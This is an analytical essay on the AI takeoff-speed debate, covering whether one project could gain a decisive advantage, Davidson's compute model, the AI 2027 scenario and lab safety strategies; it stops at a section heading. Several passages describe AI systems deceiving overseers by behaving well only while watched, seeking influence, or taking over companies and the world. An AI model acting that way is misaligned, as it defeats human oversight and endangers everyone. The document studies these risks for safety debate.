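In February 2018, two months before OpenAI published its charter, Paul Christiano, who then worked there, gave a reason to doubt that any one project would get far enough ahead to decide the outcome. His blog post "Takeoff speeds" argued that weaker AI systems would transform the world years before anyone built a superintelligence. He expected the first AGI to arrive in a world that AI had already changed drastically, while people who planned around a decisive strategic advantage tended to picture it arriving in a world much like that of 2018.

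### What "slow" means

Christiano defined takeoff speed by world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

Even a slow takeoff, with world output doubling in four years, would bring faster growth than any in history. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten. That is growth of about 2.8% a year, whereas doubling in four years takes about 19% a year.

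A slow takeoff could also feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can replace people at any work and whose output triples every year. Suppose people steadily produce 1 unit a year, and AI output reaches 1 unit in year 0. Total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years leading up to year 0, and by 100% in the year after. Over the first four years it rises from 1.01 to 2, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet two years before the one-year doubling begins, the economy has grown by only 7% over the past year.

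Kokotajlo looked for past cases in which world output doubled without a slower doubling first. The doubling in the 300 years after 1300 did not qualify because output had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period and then declined.

World output is an imperfect measure of the danger because it captures only the AI that people put to use. If laws kept useful systems off the market, a takeoff could count as fast even though researchers had watched AI improve steadily for years. Although Christiano is known as a gradualist, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

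### A slightly worse AI, sooner

His basic argument has two premises.

1. Before anyone can build an extremely capable AI, somebody can build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would increase economic growth and military power almost as much.

If takeoff is slow, the world changes enormously before the best AI arrives, and whoever builds it gains only a modest advantage over the owners of earlier AIs.

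Christiano thought investors would ensure a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their later debate, quotes his example. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Likewise, a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a smaller military advantage, and used it to seize the developer's assets.

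He accepted that AI would eventually improve itself very quickly, but he expected AI that was mediocre at AI research to come before AI that was great at it. AI might first double the speed of the whole field, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that. AI would be about as fast as human researchers when it overtook them, so its impact would then take roughly a year to double, not weeks.

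Human evolution was a difficult case for Christiano's slow-takeoff view. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but nothing close to human technology. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful and will take any easy improvement early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that has never had a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because its managers had ignored an obvious source of profit.

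### How often technologies jump

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, began a similar project on the same day. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Grace started from the question of whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. Grace thought this was possible without a sudden jump in progress, but less likely.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviewed the reasons to expect a jump and found none convincing, though it left the question open. One reason was that software is easy to copy, so the first AGI might become a vast number of AGIs almost at once. AI Impacts replied that a new audio player can also be copied onto every computer, but most computers already have one that is only slightly worse. Copying can therefore magnify a jump that has already happened, but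 it does not explain why there would be one. AI Impacts' reply to the argument from recursive self-improvement was that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world. This reply was weaker, because it does not show that a loop in AI research would be like the others.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020) also measured how often other technologies had jumped, using 38 trends from 21 case studies. It expressed the size of each jump as the number of years it put progress ahead of the earlier trend. For example, if an indicator stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, an invention that takes it to 800 today delivers 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. In 12 of the 38 trends, ten events produced jumps of more than a century that were also clear breaks from the earlier trend.

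Nuclear weapons were the most dramatic military example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020). Other examples of discontinuous progress included an Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables and a high-temperature superconductor.

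The researchers had chosen trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. But Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought. The two AI trends in the study, chess programs and image recognition, contained no jumps larger than ten years.

Some details of the study support Christiano's view. Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years. This pattern fits the idea that progress is smoother when many people compete to improve something valuable.

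But the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could cross the ocean. When their range passed about 1,600 miles in 1919, the record speed for crossing it roughly quadrupled. AI could make a similar jump in power if some dangerous ability is useless until it is nearly complete.

### Drexler's services and Garfinkel's doubts

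Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether there would be a single self-improving AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of further AI services. AI would speed up its own development as researchers automated more of their own tasks, but the improvement would happen across the whole research process and would not require a program that rewrote itself and pursued its own goals.

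A translation system, for example, might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry, but it would still only turn one text into another. Its developers could test a stable version before releasing it. Drexler expected people to gain broad experience of AI systems that misbehaved without causing a catastrophe. He also thought that highly capable AI security services could restrain a dangerous agent that somebody built later. In Yudkowsky's 2008 picture, everyone else's systems would have been too weak to restrain such an agent.

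Drexler thought AI could advance surprisingly fast, and that accelerating progress could strongly concentrate capabilities. His model gives reasons to doubt that one program will escape everyone's control, but one company could still own most of the AI services.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute, examined the classic arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom in a 2018 talk and a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours. He pointed out that these arguments relied heavily on the assumption that one AI would become overwhelmingly powerful in a world with nothing else like it. That assumption fails if AI improves gradually.

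Garfinkel also doubted that developers would build a highly capable system first and worry about its goals afterwards, because training usually shapes abilities and goals together. A cleaning robot that breaks the furniture is not yet good at cleaning, so its makers have to correct its behaviour before they have a product. He concluded that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the weight people placed on them, not that AI was safe. His point about training is strongest for faults that people can see, since customers would not complain about a system that behaved well only while somebody was watching it.

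### How the single-project case lost support

Together these arguments undermined several steps in the case for a decisive project, but not all for the same reason.

| Step in the case for one project | Gradualist reply | Belief at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The first project to build AGI will be far ahead of everyone else. | Rivals will own systems that are nearly as good, and will have the income to improve them. | Speed, and whether takeoff is local |
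| Nobody outside the project will react in time. | Large economic and military effects will warn rivals and governments years in advance. | Speed |
| The project must solve alignment before takeoff, at the first attempt. | Developers can test their methods on weaker systems and correct them. | Difficulty, with speed deciding how many attempts there are |

The first two replies could be correct even if alignment were impossible, but the third requires both a slow takeoff and weaker systems that fail in ways similar to stronger ones. A person can therefore accept Christiano's view of takeoff speed and still think alignment is extremely hard. But that person can no longer expect a single careful project to have enough power to protect everyone else. In the terms of Yudkowsky's 2008 table, the problem changes from making the first AI safe to making most AIs safe.

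The speed of takeoff also changes what people worried about AI should do. According to Astral Codex Ten, whoever has the first AI in a fast takeoff controls the process and can bypass the usual lobbying of governments. In a slow takeoff, there are many opportunities to influence events, but nobody has overall control. Technical plans made far in advance then matter less, and the ability to steer governments and companies matters more.

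Christiano's argument did not rule out a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo replied in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a shorter lead may be enough when technology improves faster.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage and then debated Christiano in an online chat. Yudkowsky agreed that, in some sense, a slightly worse AI would usually come first, but he denied that it would have nearly as much impact as the better one. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now had 10% of Amazon's market value. He expected world output to keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone.

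In the transcript of his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky also argued against counting on early warning. He thought regulation would keep useful AI from changing the economy much, because a lack of cleverness was no longer what held the economy back. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. An AI that could build houses would run into the laws that stop people from building them, but a hostile AI would ignore such laws. Even if the danger became obvious, he did not expect governments to respond sensibly. They had plainly noticed the Covid pandemic, yet they had not rushed to build more vaccine factories.

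He objected that tests on weaker systems could miss deception by stronger ones. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to behave well, because people would probably catch it, but it loses that reason once it is certain it can hide everything. A small gain in ability could therefore change its behaviour completely. The operators of the weaker system might even count it as a success that their AI had learned to avoid whatever they disliked.

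Yudkowsky also thought one team could still pull ahead. Christiano's argument required investors to know which line of research led to AGI and to be spending heavily on it already. Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from places where few people are looking. Before DeepMind built its Go program AlphaGo, many companies were investing in better software, but no other team of comparable size and computing power was trying to build anything similar.

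He also objected that the rival in Christiano's scenario, who uses a slightly weaker AI to get rich or seize the leader's assets, must be able to control that AI. If alignment is hard, a sensible developer would hold such a system back until it could be used to stop others from destroying the world, so there would be fewer profitable products along the way and less public warning. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard therefore has some reason to expect a more sudden takeoff, at least as it appears to outsiders.

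Christiano answered that AlphaGo had stood out because a large laboratory had entered a field of small projects, and that even this jump equaled only a few years of progress. He predicted that the world would be investing trillions of dollars in AI before the end, which would leave few easy improvements for one team to find. Yudkowsky said that his own model nearly ruled out AI revenues in the trillions. Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to let AI speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

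Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, because the world Yudkowsky expected could look much like the one Christiano expected until the disaster. Months later they bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within a few years. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky's view of how predictable progress is, but it is little evidence of whether one project will leave the others behind.

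Astral Codex Ten found Christiano more persuasive overall, and a forecasting site put the chance of a slow takeoff, by his definition, at 69%. But that figure had fallen by about four points after the debate, and the median answer in a small survey moved toward Yudkowsky's view.

### Cooperation instead of a winner

If several developers reach each stage of AI development at about the same time, safety depends on how they treat one another. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety even when all of them would prefer to spend more. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large benefit if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone,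 a small gain for one that exploits the others, and a bad outcome for all if nobody cooperates.

A simple game shows how these fit together. Two companies each decide whether to take costly precautions, and one of them believes the other will do so with probability *p*. Its payoff is *a* if both take precautions, *b* if it alone does, *c* if only the other does, and *d* if neither does. Precautions are worthwhile if

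*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

If the company's payoff is 4 when both companies take precautions, 0 when only it does, 3 when only its rival does, and 2 when neither does, it should take precautions if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. But if the payoff when only the rival takes precautions is 5 instead of 3, the company does better by skipping them, however likely the rival is to take them.

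Beliefs about takeoff affect *c*. A company that expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage will put a very high value on getting ahead while its rival is being careful. If it expects the rival to catch up within months, it gains less by cutting corners. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield accordingly recommended correcting exaggerated talk of an AI arms race. They also proposed joint safety research, more outside oversight and rewards for companies that meet high standards. Their approach does not require anyone to identify a trustworthy leader, but a few cooperating companies may still have to deal with a newcomer that has not agreed to cooperate.

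### Failures without a villain

A slow takeoff could also go badly in ways that a careful leader would do little to prevent. Christiano described two of them in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, companies and governments use AI to pursue measurable goals, such as higher profits or less reported crime, instead of what people care about, and society gradually loses its ability to change course. In the second, some AI systems learn to seek influence and behave well as long as that serves them. A war or natural disaster then sets off many failures at once, and people cannot recover control.

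Neither story requires a project to leap ahead of the rest of the world. Christiano still thought alignment was the central technical problem, but solving it in one laboratory would not be enough if everyone else used systems with the same faults.

Andrew Critch put more of the blame on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagined one company after another handing its management to AI systems because automated firms outcompete the rest. The firms increasingly trade with each other and become too fast and complicated for people to regulate. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, such as drinking water and breathable air. If one company slows down, others take its place, so replacing a reckless developer with a careful one would not change the result.

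Critch's story partly depends on poor alignment, since managers that truly served their shareholders would not leave them without air. But it also shows why having many near-equal developers does not guarantee safety. Bostrom had suggested in 2005 that a singleton could end this kind of destructive competition. Critch instead wanted researchers to study how AI systems, companies and governments affect one another.

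## Whether a small lead can be decisive in a gradual takeoff

Many people who accepted Christiano's picture of a slow takeoff concluded that no single project could dominate the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, disputed that conclusion in 2019, although he accepted the picture. He had heard Christiano say that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that even in that future there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

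### Thirty years of history in three

Kokotajlo's argument has four steps.

1. Since the Industrial Revolution began, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.
2. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough.
3. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology.
4. The leader can keep its lead for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

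For the first step he borrowed the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. The comparison leaves out supplies, since an army sent back in time would soon need fuel and spare parts available only in its own period, but it still illustrates how large an advantage a few decades of progress could give. Several powers were always near the technological frontier and held one another back, so no country conquered the world.

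Kokotajlo disagreed with the usual objection that a project could pull away only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined, because the leader can use everyone else's published work as well as its own secrets. Suppose the world publishes 90 innovations a year, the leader makes 10 more, the runner-up makes 8, and each keeps its own secret. The leader gains 100 a year and the runner-up 98, so the gap grows even though the leader makes less than a tenth of all the innovations.

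Hoarding works only if a project can keep its research secret and find someone to fund it. Kokotajlo did not expect spying to speed up as much as research, because spies and employees would still be human. DeepMind's parent company kept covering its losses of about a billion dollars a year. Britain had tried and failed to hoard its early industrial technology, but he thought secrets leak far more from a whole economy than from one company. Rivals could pool their research to catch up, but he expected such coalitions to be hard to form and thought a successful one would amount to another project that might gain a decisive advantage.

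He feared that the leading project's AI would seize power if the people in the project failed to align it. He did not expect those people to seize power themselves. If they aligned it, they might use their position to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects, which is close to what MIRI called a pivotal act.

### The mistake in the fourth step

In early 2021 Kokotajlo reviewed his own post and recommended leaving it out of a collection of the forum's best writing. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

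Suppose the leader is 30 ideas ahead and its rival gains 10 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If the whole field then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 100 ideas a year and covers those 30 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to be 300 ideas ahead, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace. The acceleration therefore brings the leader no closer to dominance, because it shortens the lead it has and the lead it needs for dominance by the same factor.

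He compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This assumes that every project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them then grows slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

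A commenter thought the main claim still held, since a decisive advantage was still possible. Kokotajlo replied that his argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because a takeoff spread over many projects tends to erode any one project's lead.

He withdrew only the claim that the lead would probably last. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if a project could keep it, and that such leads were common. He also thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

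Christiano had agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than through war. The company's own AI systems would probably have taken it over first. This answers the objection about size, but it makes the 30-year figure less useful, since that figure came from wars between countries.

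### Research that speeds itself up

Whether a small lead could be decisive now depended on where the acceleration came from. If it came from the world economy, the leader would gain little on its rivals. If it came from AI systems that the leader kept for its own research, the leader would progress faster than its rivals, and the growth they shared would matter less.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) modelled how quickly such research could move. Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. In the model, abilities rise continuously with "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Effective compute rises faster as AI does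 more of the research on chips and algorithms.

Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. Effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year between those two points, and perhaps a hundredfold. The gap would take 5.7 years to close at fivefold a year and two years at a hundredfold. But the gap might be much smaller. Human brains have only about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and on the scaling rules of the time, training a model three times larger took about ten times the compute. If the gap were only tenfold, it would close in about 17 months at the slower rate and six months at the faster one.

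Even without a sudden jump, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at about 15%, and in under five years at about 60%. In simulations, automated research made the takeoff about 2.5 times shorter. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to skiing down Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but also fast and terrifying.

Davidson also weakened the argument that everyone would see a slow takeoff coming. Companies and regulators might take years to deploy a new system across the economy, while AI laboratories could use it in their own research almost at once. A laboratory might even prefer to keep its best system for that purpose. Davidson estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI would be able to overpower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy, about 3% of world output. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff relies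 on the growth of world output, which could fail to reflect much of what was happening inside the laboratories.

Davidson forecast when such systems would exist, but not how many companies would have them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) described the same kind of acceleration inside one company. In this scenario, a fictional American developer called OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that can do AI research. In early 2026, its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. This multiplier rises to three in January 2027, ten by June and about fifty by September. Each system builds on the one before, but only nine months pass between the first AI that outperforms the best human programmers and a superintelligence.

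In the scenario "AI 2027", China's leading developer is about six months behind in mid-2026. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of OpenBrain's best model, and by August the gap has shrunk to two months. But by then OpenBrain's research is moving at 25 times the human rate, and its rival's at ten times. At OpenBrain's speed, two months equal more than four years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so the lead still matters even though the theft shortened it.

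In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain that they reached these dates by estimating how long people would need for each stage without help from AI, then dividing by the speed-up AI would provide. People working alone might need 19 years to get from an AI as good as the best human AI researcher to one that was vastly better. With AI speeding up the work 25-fold at the start and 250-fold by the end, it would take about four months. Their median estimate for getting from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence was about a year, but their 80% range ran from three months to beyond 2100. They acknowledged relying heavily on intuition.

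Lifland has since become less confident of such a quick climb. In a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave a median of two years for roughly the same climb and a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more. Lifland also described a mistake in the forecast of how soon AI would automate programming. The team had assumed that an AI that doubles the speed of research today would keep progress moving twice as fast, even though later discoveries are harder to make.

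Their newer model compares how much each tenfold gain in software efficiency increases the effective research effort with how much more accumulated research the next tenfold gain requires. Effort increases mainly because the AI gets better at choosing experiments. If effort triples with each gain and the research required only doubles, each round takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. If the research required grows fivefold instead, each round takes about two-thirds longer. Nobody has measured these quantities well. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found AI increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, but that alone does not show which case applies.

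### How much progress fits into a lead

A short lead can grow when the leader automates its research first. Suppose one project is six months ahead when it does this and starts moving ten times faster. Its rival continues at the old rate and reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old rate. If the rival then speeds up tenfold too, it stays six months behind on the calendar, but those six months now amount to five years of work at the old rate.

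Leaks make a large difference, and so does their timing. The table shows how far ahead the leader is when its rival automates, measured in progress at the old rate.

| Initial lead | Speed-up | No leaks | Half the gains leak, but only as the rival automates | Half the gains leak immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 times | 5 years | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1 year | 6 months | 6 months |
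| 3 months | 10 times | 2.5 years | 15 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 2 times | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |

In the last column, the leaks also help the rival to automate sooner. In the first row, the rival makes one month's progress each month by itself and gains another five from the leader, so it covers the six months to the leader's starting point in one month. The leader is then only ten months ahead. If half of what the leader learns leaks at once, it can never be more than a year ahead when the rival automates, however fast it moves. This makes secrecy at least as important as speed. With a speed-up of two, a leader that loses half its gains only keeps its original six-month lead.

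The five-year figure is generous in two other ways. First, it applies the tenfold speed-up to all AI progress. In *AI 2027*, about half of normal progress comes from additional computing power, which OpenBrain's researchers cannot obtain ten times faster. Ten times the algorithmic progress therefore means only about five times the total, and a six-month lead grows to about two and a half years. Second, automated researchers need chips to run their experiments, and *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* treats a shortage of chips as the best objection to the idea of a takeoff driven by software.

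Second, it assumes there are five years' worth of improvements left to find. *AI 2027* gives the example of a field in which people would run out of improvements after five to ten years. An AI working 100 times faster would run out in 18 to 37 days. The leader would then stop gaining, and a rival a few months behind could catch up, so the leader would have to use its advantage before that happened.

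People who expect software to drive the takeoff often consider a tenfold speed-up plausible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 20% chance that at least ten years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 40% chance that at least three years' worth would fit into four months, nine times the normal speed.

A few years of progress in AI might not be decisive. It is much less than the 30 years in Kokotajlo's comparison, and it covers only one technology. A company would still have to turn better software into weapons, money or political influence. Defence officials in *AI 2027* worry that a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattacks, which depend mostly on software. The same lead would help a country less if it had to build aircraft or missiles to take advantage of it.

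### Smoothness, duration and concentration

The argument that a slow takeoff would produce no dominant leader conflates three questions: whether progress is smooth, how long takeoff lasts, and whether one project keeps the best systems to itself.

Christiano's argument assumes smooth progress, in which a slightly worse AI comes before a better one. This keeps any one project from dominating only if somebody else owns the slightly worse AI. In *AI 2027*, the same company owns both and uses the worse one to build the better one. Christiano's case against a decisive project therefore depends above all on low concentration of AI ownership. His expectation that governments will have years of warning depends on a long takeoff and on AI being used where governments can see it. Learning from mistakes on weaker systems requires both smooth progress and time.

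Yudkowsky's 2008 case depends on one project gaining a great deal of power before anyone else can respond. This could happen without a sudden jump, through several months of smooth progress inside a single company. But if progress is smooth, supporters of the case have to explain why leaks, departing employees and published research would not keep other projects close behind.

Since *AI 2027* appeared, the evidence has moved against its assumption of one clear front-runner. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario has a single leader mainly because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team started writing in early 2024, thanks to a head start in computing power. Computing power has since spread among several companies, and Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. A close race would probably narrow the gap between a company's internal and released systems and leave more centres of power to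 check one another, but the companies would trust each other less and hurry more.

Governments could still concentrate AI development in one company, even though the market has not. Lifland pointed out that even if companies are nearly level, one that the government favours could probably crush the rest. In *AI 2027*, the White House plans to seize the data centres of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

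## A company's lead as a safety margin

From 2022, people at or close to the leading AI companies revived the case for a careful front-runner. It had to be far enough ahead to slow down and test its systems, and successful enough that other developers would copy its standards, but it no longer had to dominate anyone. The case depends on the safety margin, which is the part of a lead that a developer can give up for safety work before a rival overtakes it.

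A company can use this margin to slow down without stopping completely. If it is six months ahead and works at 80% of its closest rival's pace, its lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month, so it stays in front for 30 months. With a three-month lead, it would stay in front for only 15 months. The usable margin is smaller in practice, because a company can only guess how far its rivals have got and has to keep some of its lead in reserve.

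### Karnofsky's minefield

Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described the developer's dilemma in "Racing through a minefield" (2022). A company close to building extremely powerful AI might cause a catastrophe by hurrying, but if it waits, someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system first. Karnofsky compared this to a race through a minefield in which one mine could endanger all the runners.

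He divided developers into cautious and incautious ones, and hoped that the cautious developers together would always be strong enough to "contain" the others. If the cautious developers all stopped building AI, the incautious ones would probably end up with the stronger systems. Cautious developers therefore had to stay near the front while they worked on alignment, looked for evidence of danger and tried to strike deals with competitors. Once they were confident that a system was safe, they should deploy it quickly. It could patch security holes, speed up safety research and help governments watch for dangerous projects.

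This plan is closer to Christiano's gradual help than to a pivotal act, since several developers can contribute and none has to control the rest. But Karnofsky acknowledged that governments might have to act drastically, and with limited information, against a dangerous project.

He assumed that misalignment was a serious risk and that developers would find it hard to tell whether a system was misaligned. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, he thought the situation would be nerve-wracking, because some of the many developers might not make the extra effort.

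A lead can make it safer for a cautious developer to delay release. As a rough example, suppose that only the first powerful system matters. The developer thinks its system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if released now and 5% after another year of work, while a careless rival's system has a 40% chance. Waiting is safer if the rival has less than a 43% chance of finishing within the year, which is more likely with a longer lead. But if the developer wrongly puts its current risk at 10%, it will wait only if the rival's chance of finishing is below 14%. Karnofsky warned in a footnote that developers would easily convince themselves that their own systems were safer than other people's.

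### Short timelines and a slow takeoff

OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond", from February 2023, is based on the belief that AI can improve gradually enough for people to learn from each version. OpenAI thought stopping AI development forever was neither possible nor desirable. It planned to release increasingly powerful systems and correct what went wrong, so that it would have to get fewer things right on the first try. It also thought its best safety work had come from work with its most capable models, which gave it a reason to stay at the frontier.

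The company preferred short timelines, meaning that AGI arrives soon, with a slow takeoff. The main technical reason was that if AGI comes late, the world will have many more chips, and whoever finds the last missing idea could use a huge number of them at once. If it comes early, further progress has to wait for new chips. On this reasoning, hurrying now would make the dangerous final stage slower.

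The argument for hurrying to avoid a chip surplus assumes that the chip supply would grow at much the same rate whatever AI companies did. But successful AI products attract money to chip production, so a company that hurries may help create the surplus it wanted to avoid. Hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research before AGI, which is a small loss only if most of the useful research has to wait for advanced models.

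OpenAI did not expect its own lead to be a sufficient safety margin in the final stages of the transition to AGI. It thought those stages would probably go quickly even if the transition began slowly, and that AGI projects would need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. It suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used in training.

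### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from uncertainty about how hard alignment is. It describes three kinds of scenario and a different role for Anthropic in each.

- In optimistic scenarios, existing methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are already largely sufficient. Anthropic's safety work then matters less, and misuse and economic disruption become the main worries.
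- In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the dangers, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them.
- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control an AI that is much more capable than people. Anthropic would gather evidence of this and try to persuade the world's institutions to stop anyone from building one.

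A company's lead is most useful in the intermediate scenarios, but Anthropic could not be sure which scenario it was in. It acknowledged that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until somebody built very powerful systems, so it decided to act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. This rule is demanding because a company would see well-behaved models in either case.

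Anthropic gave several reasons why safety researchers needed frontier models, the most advanced ones available. Some dangers might appear only near human level. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, work only with large models. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. Finally, if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from those models.

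The company admitted that this work could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. To limit the effect, it generally did not publish research that made AI more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only after the best public models had narrowed the gap. This delay was an early case of a company giving up part of a commercial lead.

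The essay says less about why the company would keep behaving like this. In notes on it, the software researcher Andy Matuschak objected that it did not discuss the incentives of the founders, funders and employees, who would all face strong pressure to go faster. He also objected that it did not explain why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. Anthropic's later account of a "race to the top" is an answer to the second objection.

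### What changed after 2008

The new arguments kept the idea that a careful developer should be in front, but most of the beliefs beneath it were different.

| | Yudkowsky in 2008 | The company arguments after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Probably fast, and inside one project | Gradual at first, with several developers near the front |
| Alignment | A hard problem to solve before takeoff | Of unknown difficulty, and best studied on successive models |
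| Resources | A small group with the right insights | Large models, which need a great deal of money and computing power |
| Use of the lead | To finish the first Friendly AI, which can protect everyone from later ones | To test, delay releases and influence other developers |
| Rivals | Too weak to matter after takeoff | Close enough to copy safety methods, or to overtake |

A company leading in AI has less freedom to wait than the earlier kind of leader, a small group with private donors. Such a group could, in theory, work on Friendliness for years before building anything. A company that pays for its research by selling AI has to keep releasing products that customers prefer to its rivals', so it risks its income whenever it uses its lead to delay.

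### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the race to the top as showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not as building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt published safety methods, and the public can use detailed risk analyses to hold developers to account.

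Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few did, he wrote, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes had a similar effect.

He also acknowledged "a real tension". The race to the top works better for the leading company because it has more influence over others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He added in a footnote that a company that is not in the lead can still influence others, though less.

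There is some evidence that safety practices spread. Anthropic (2026), reviewing its own record, noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies had begun filtering requests for help with biological weapons. It is hard to know how much of this Anthropic caused. Its framework drew on one that Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals were developing, and on proposals from several governments, so other companies were responding to many of the same influences.

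The practices that spread were also fairly easy to adopt. Anthropic found that it could introduce its current safeguards alone without too much difficulty, but thought that stronger ones might be impossible without help. It cited a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". A company may add a filter to compete for staff, but it is much less likely to stop training for six months for that reason.

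### What Anthropic promised about pausing

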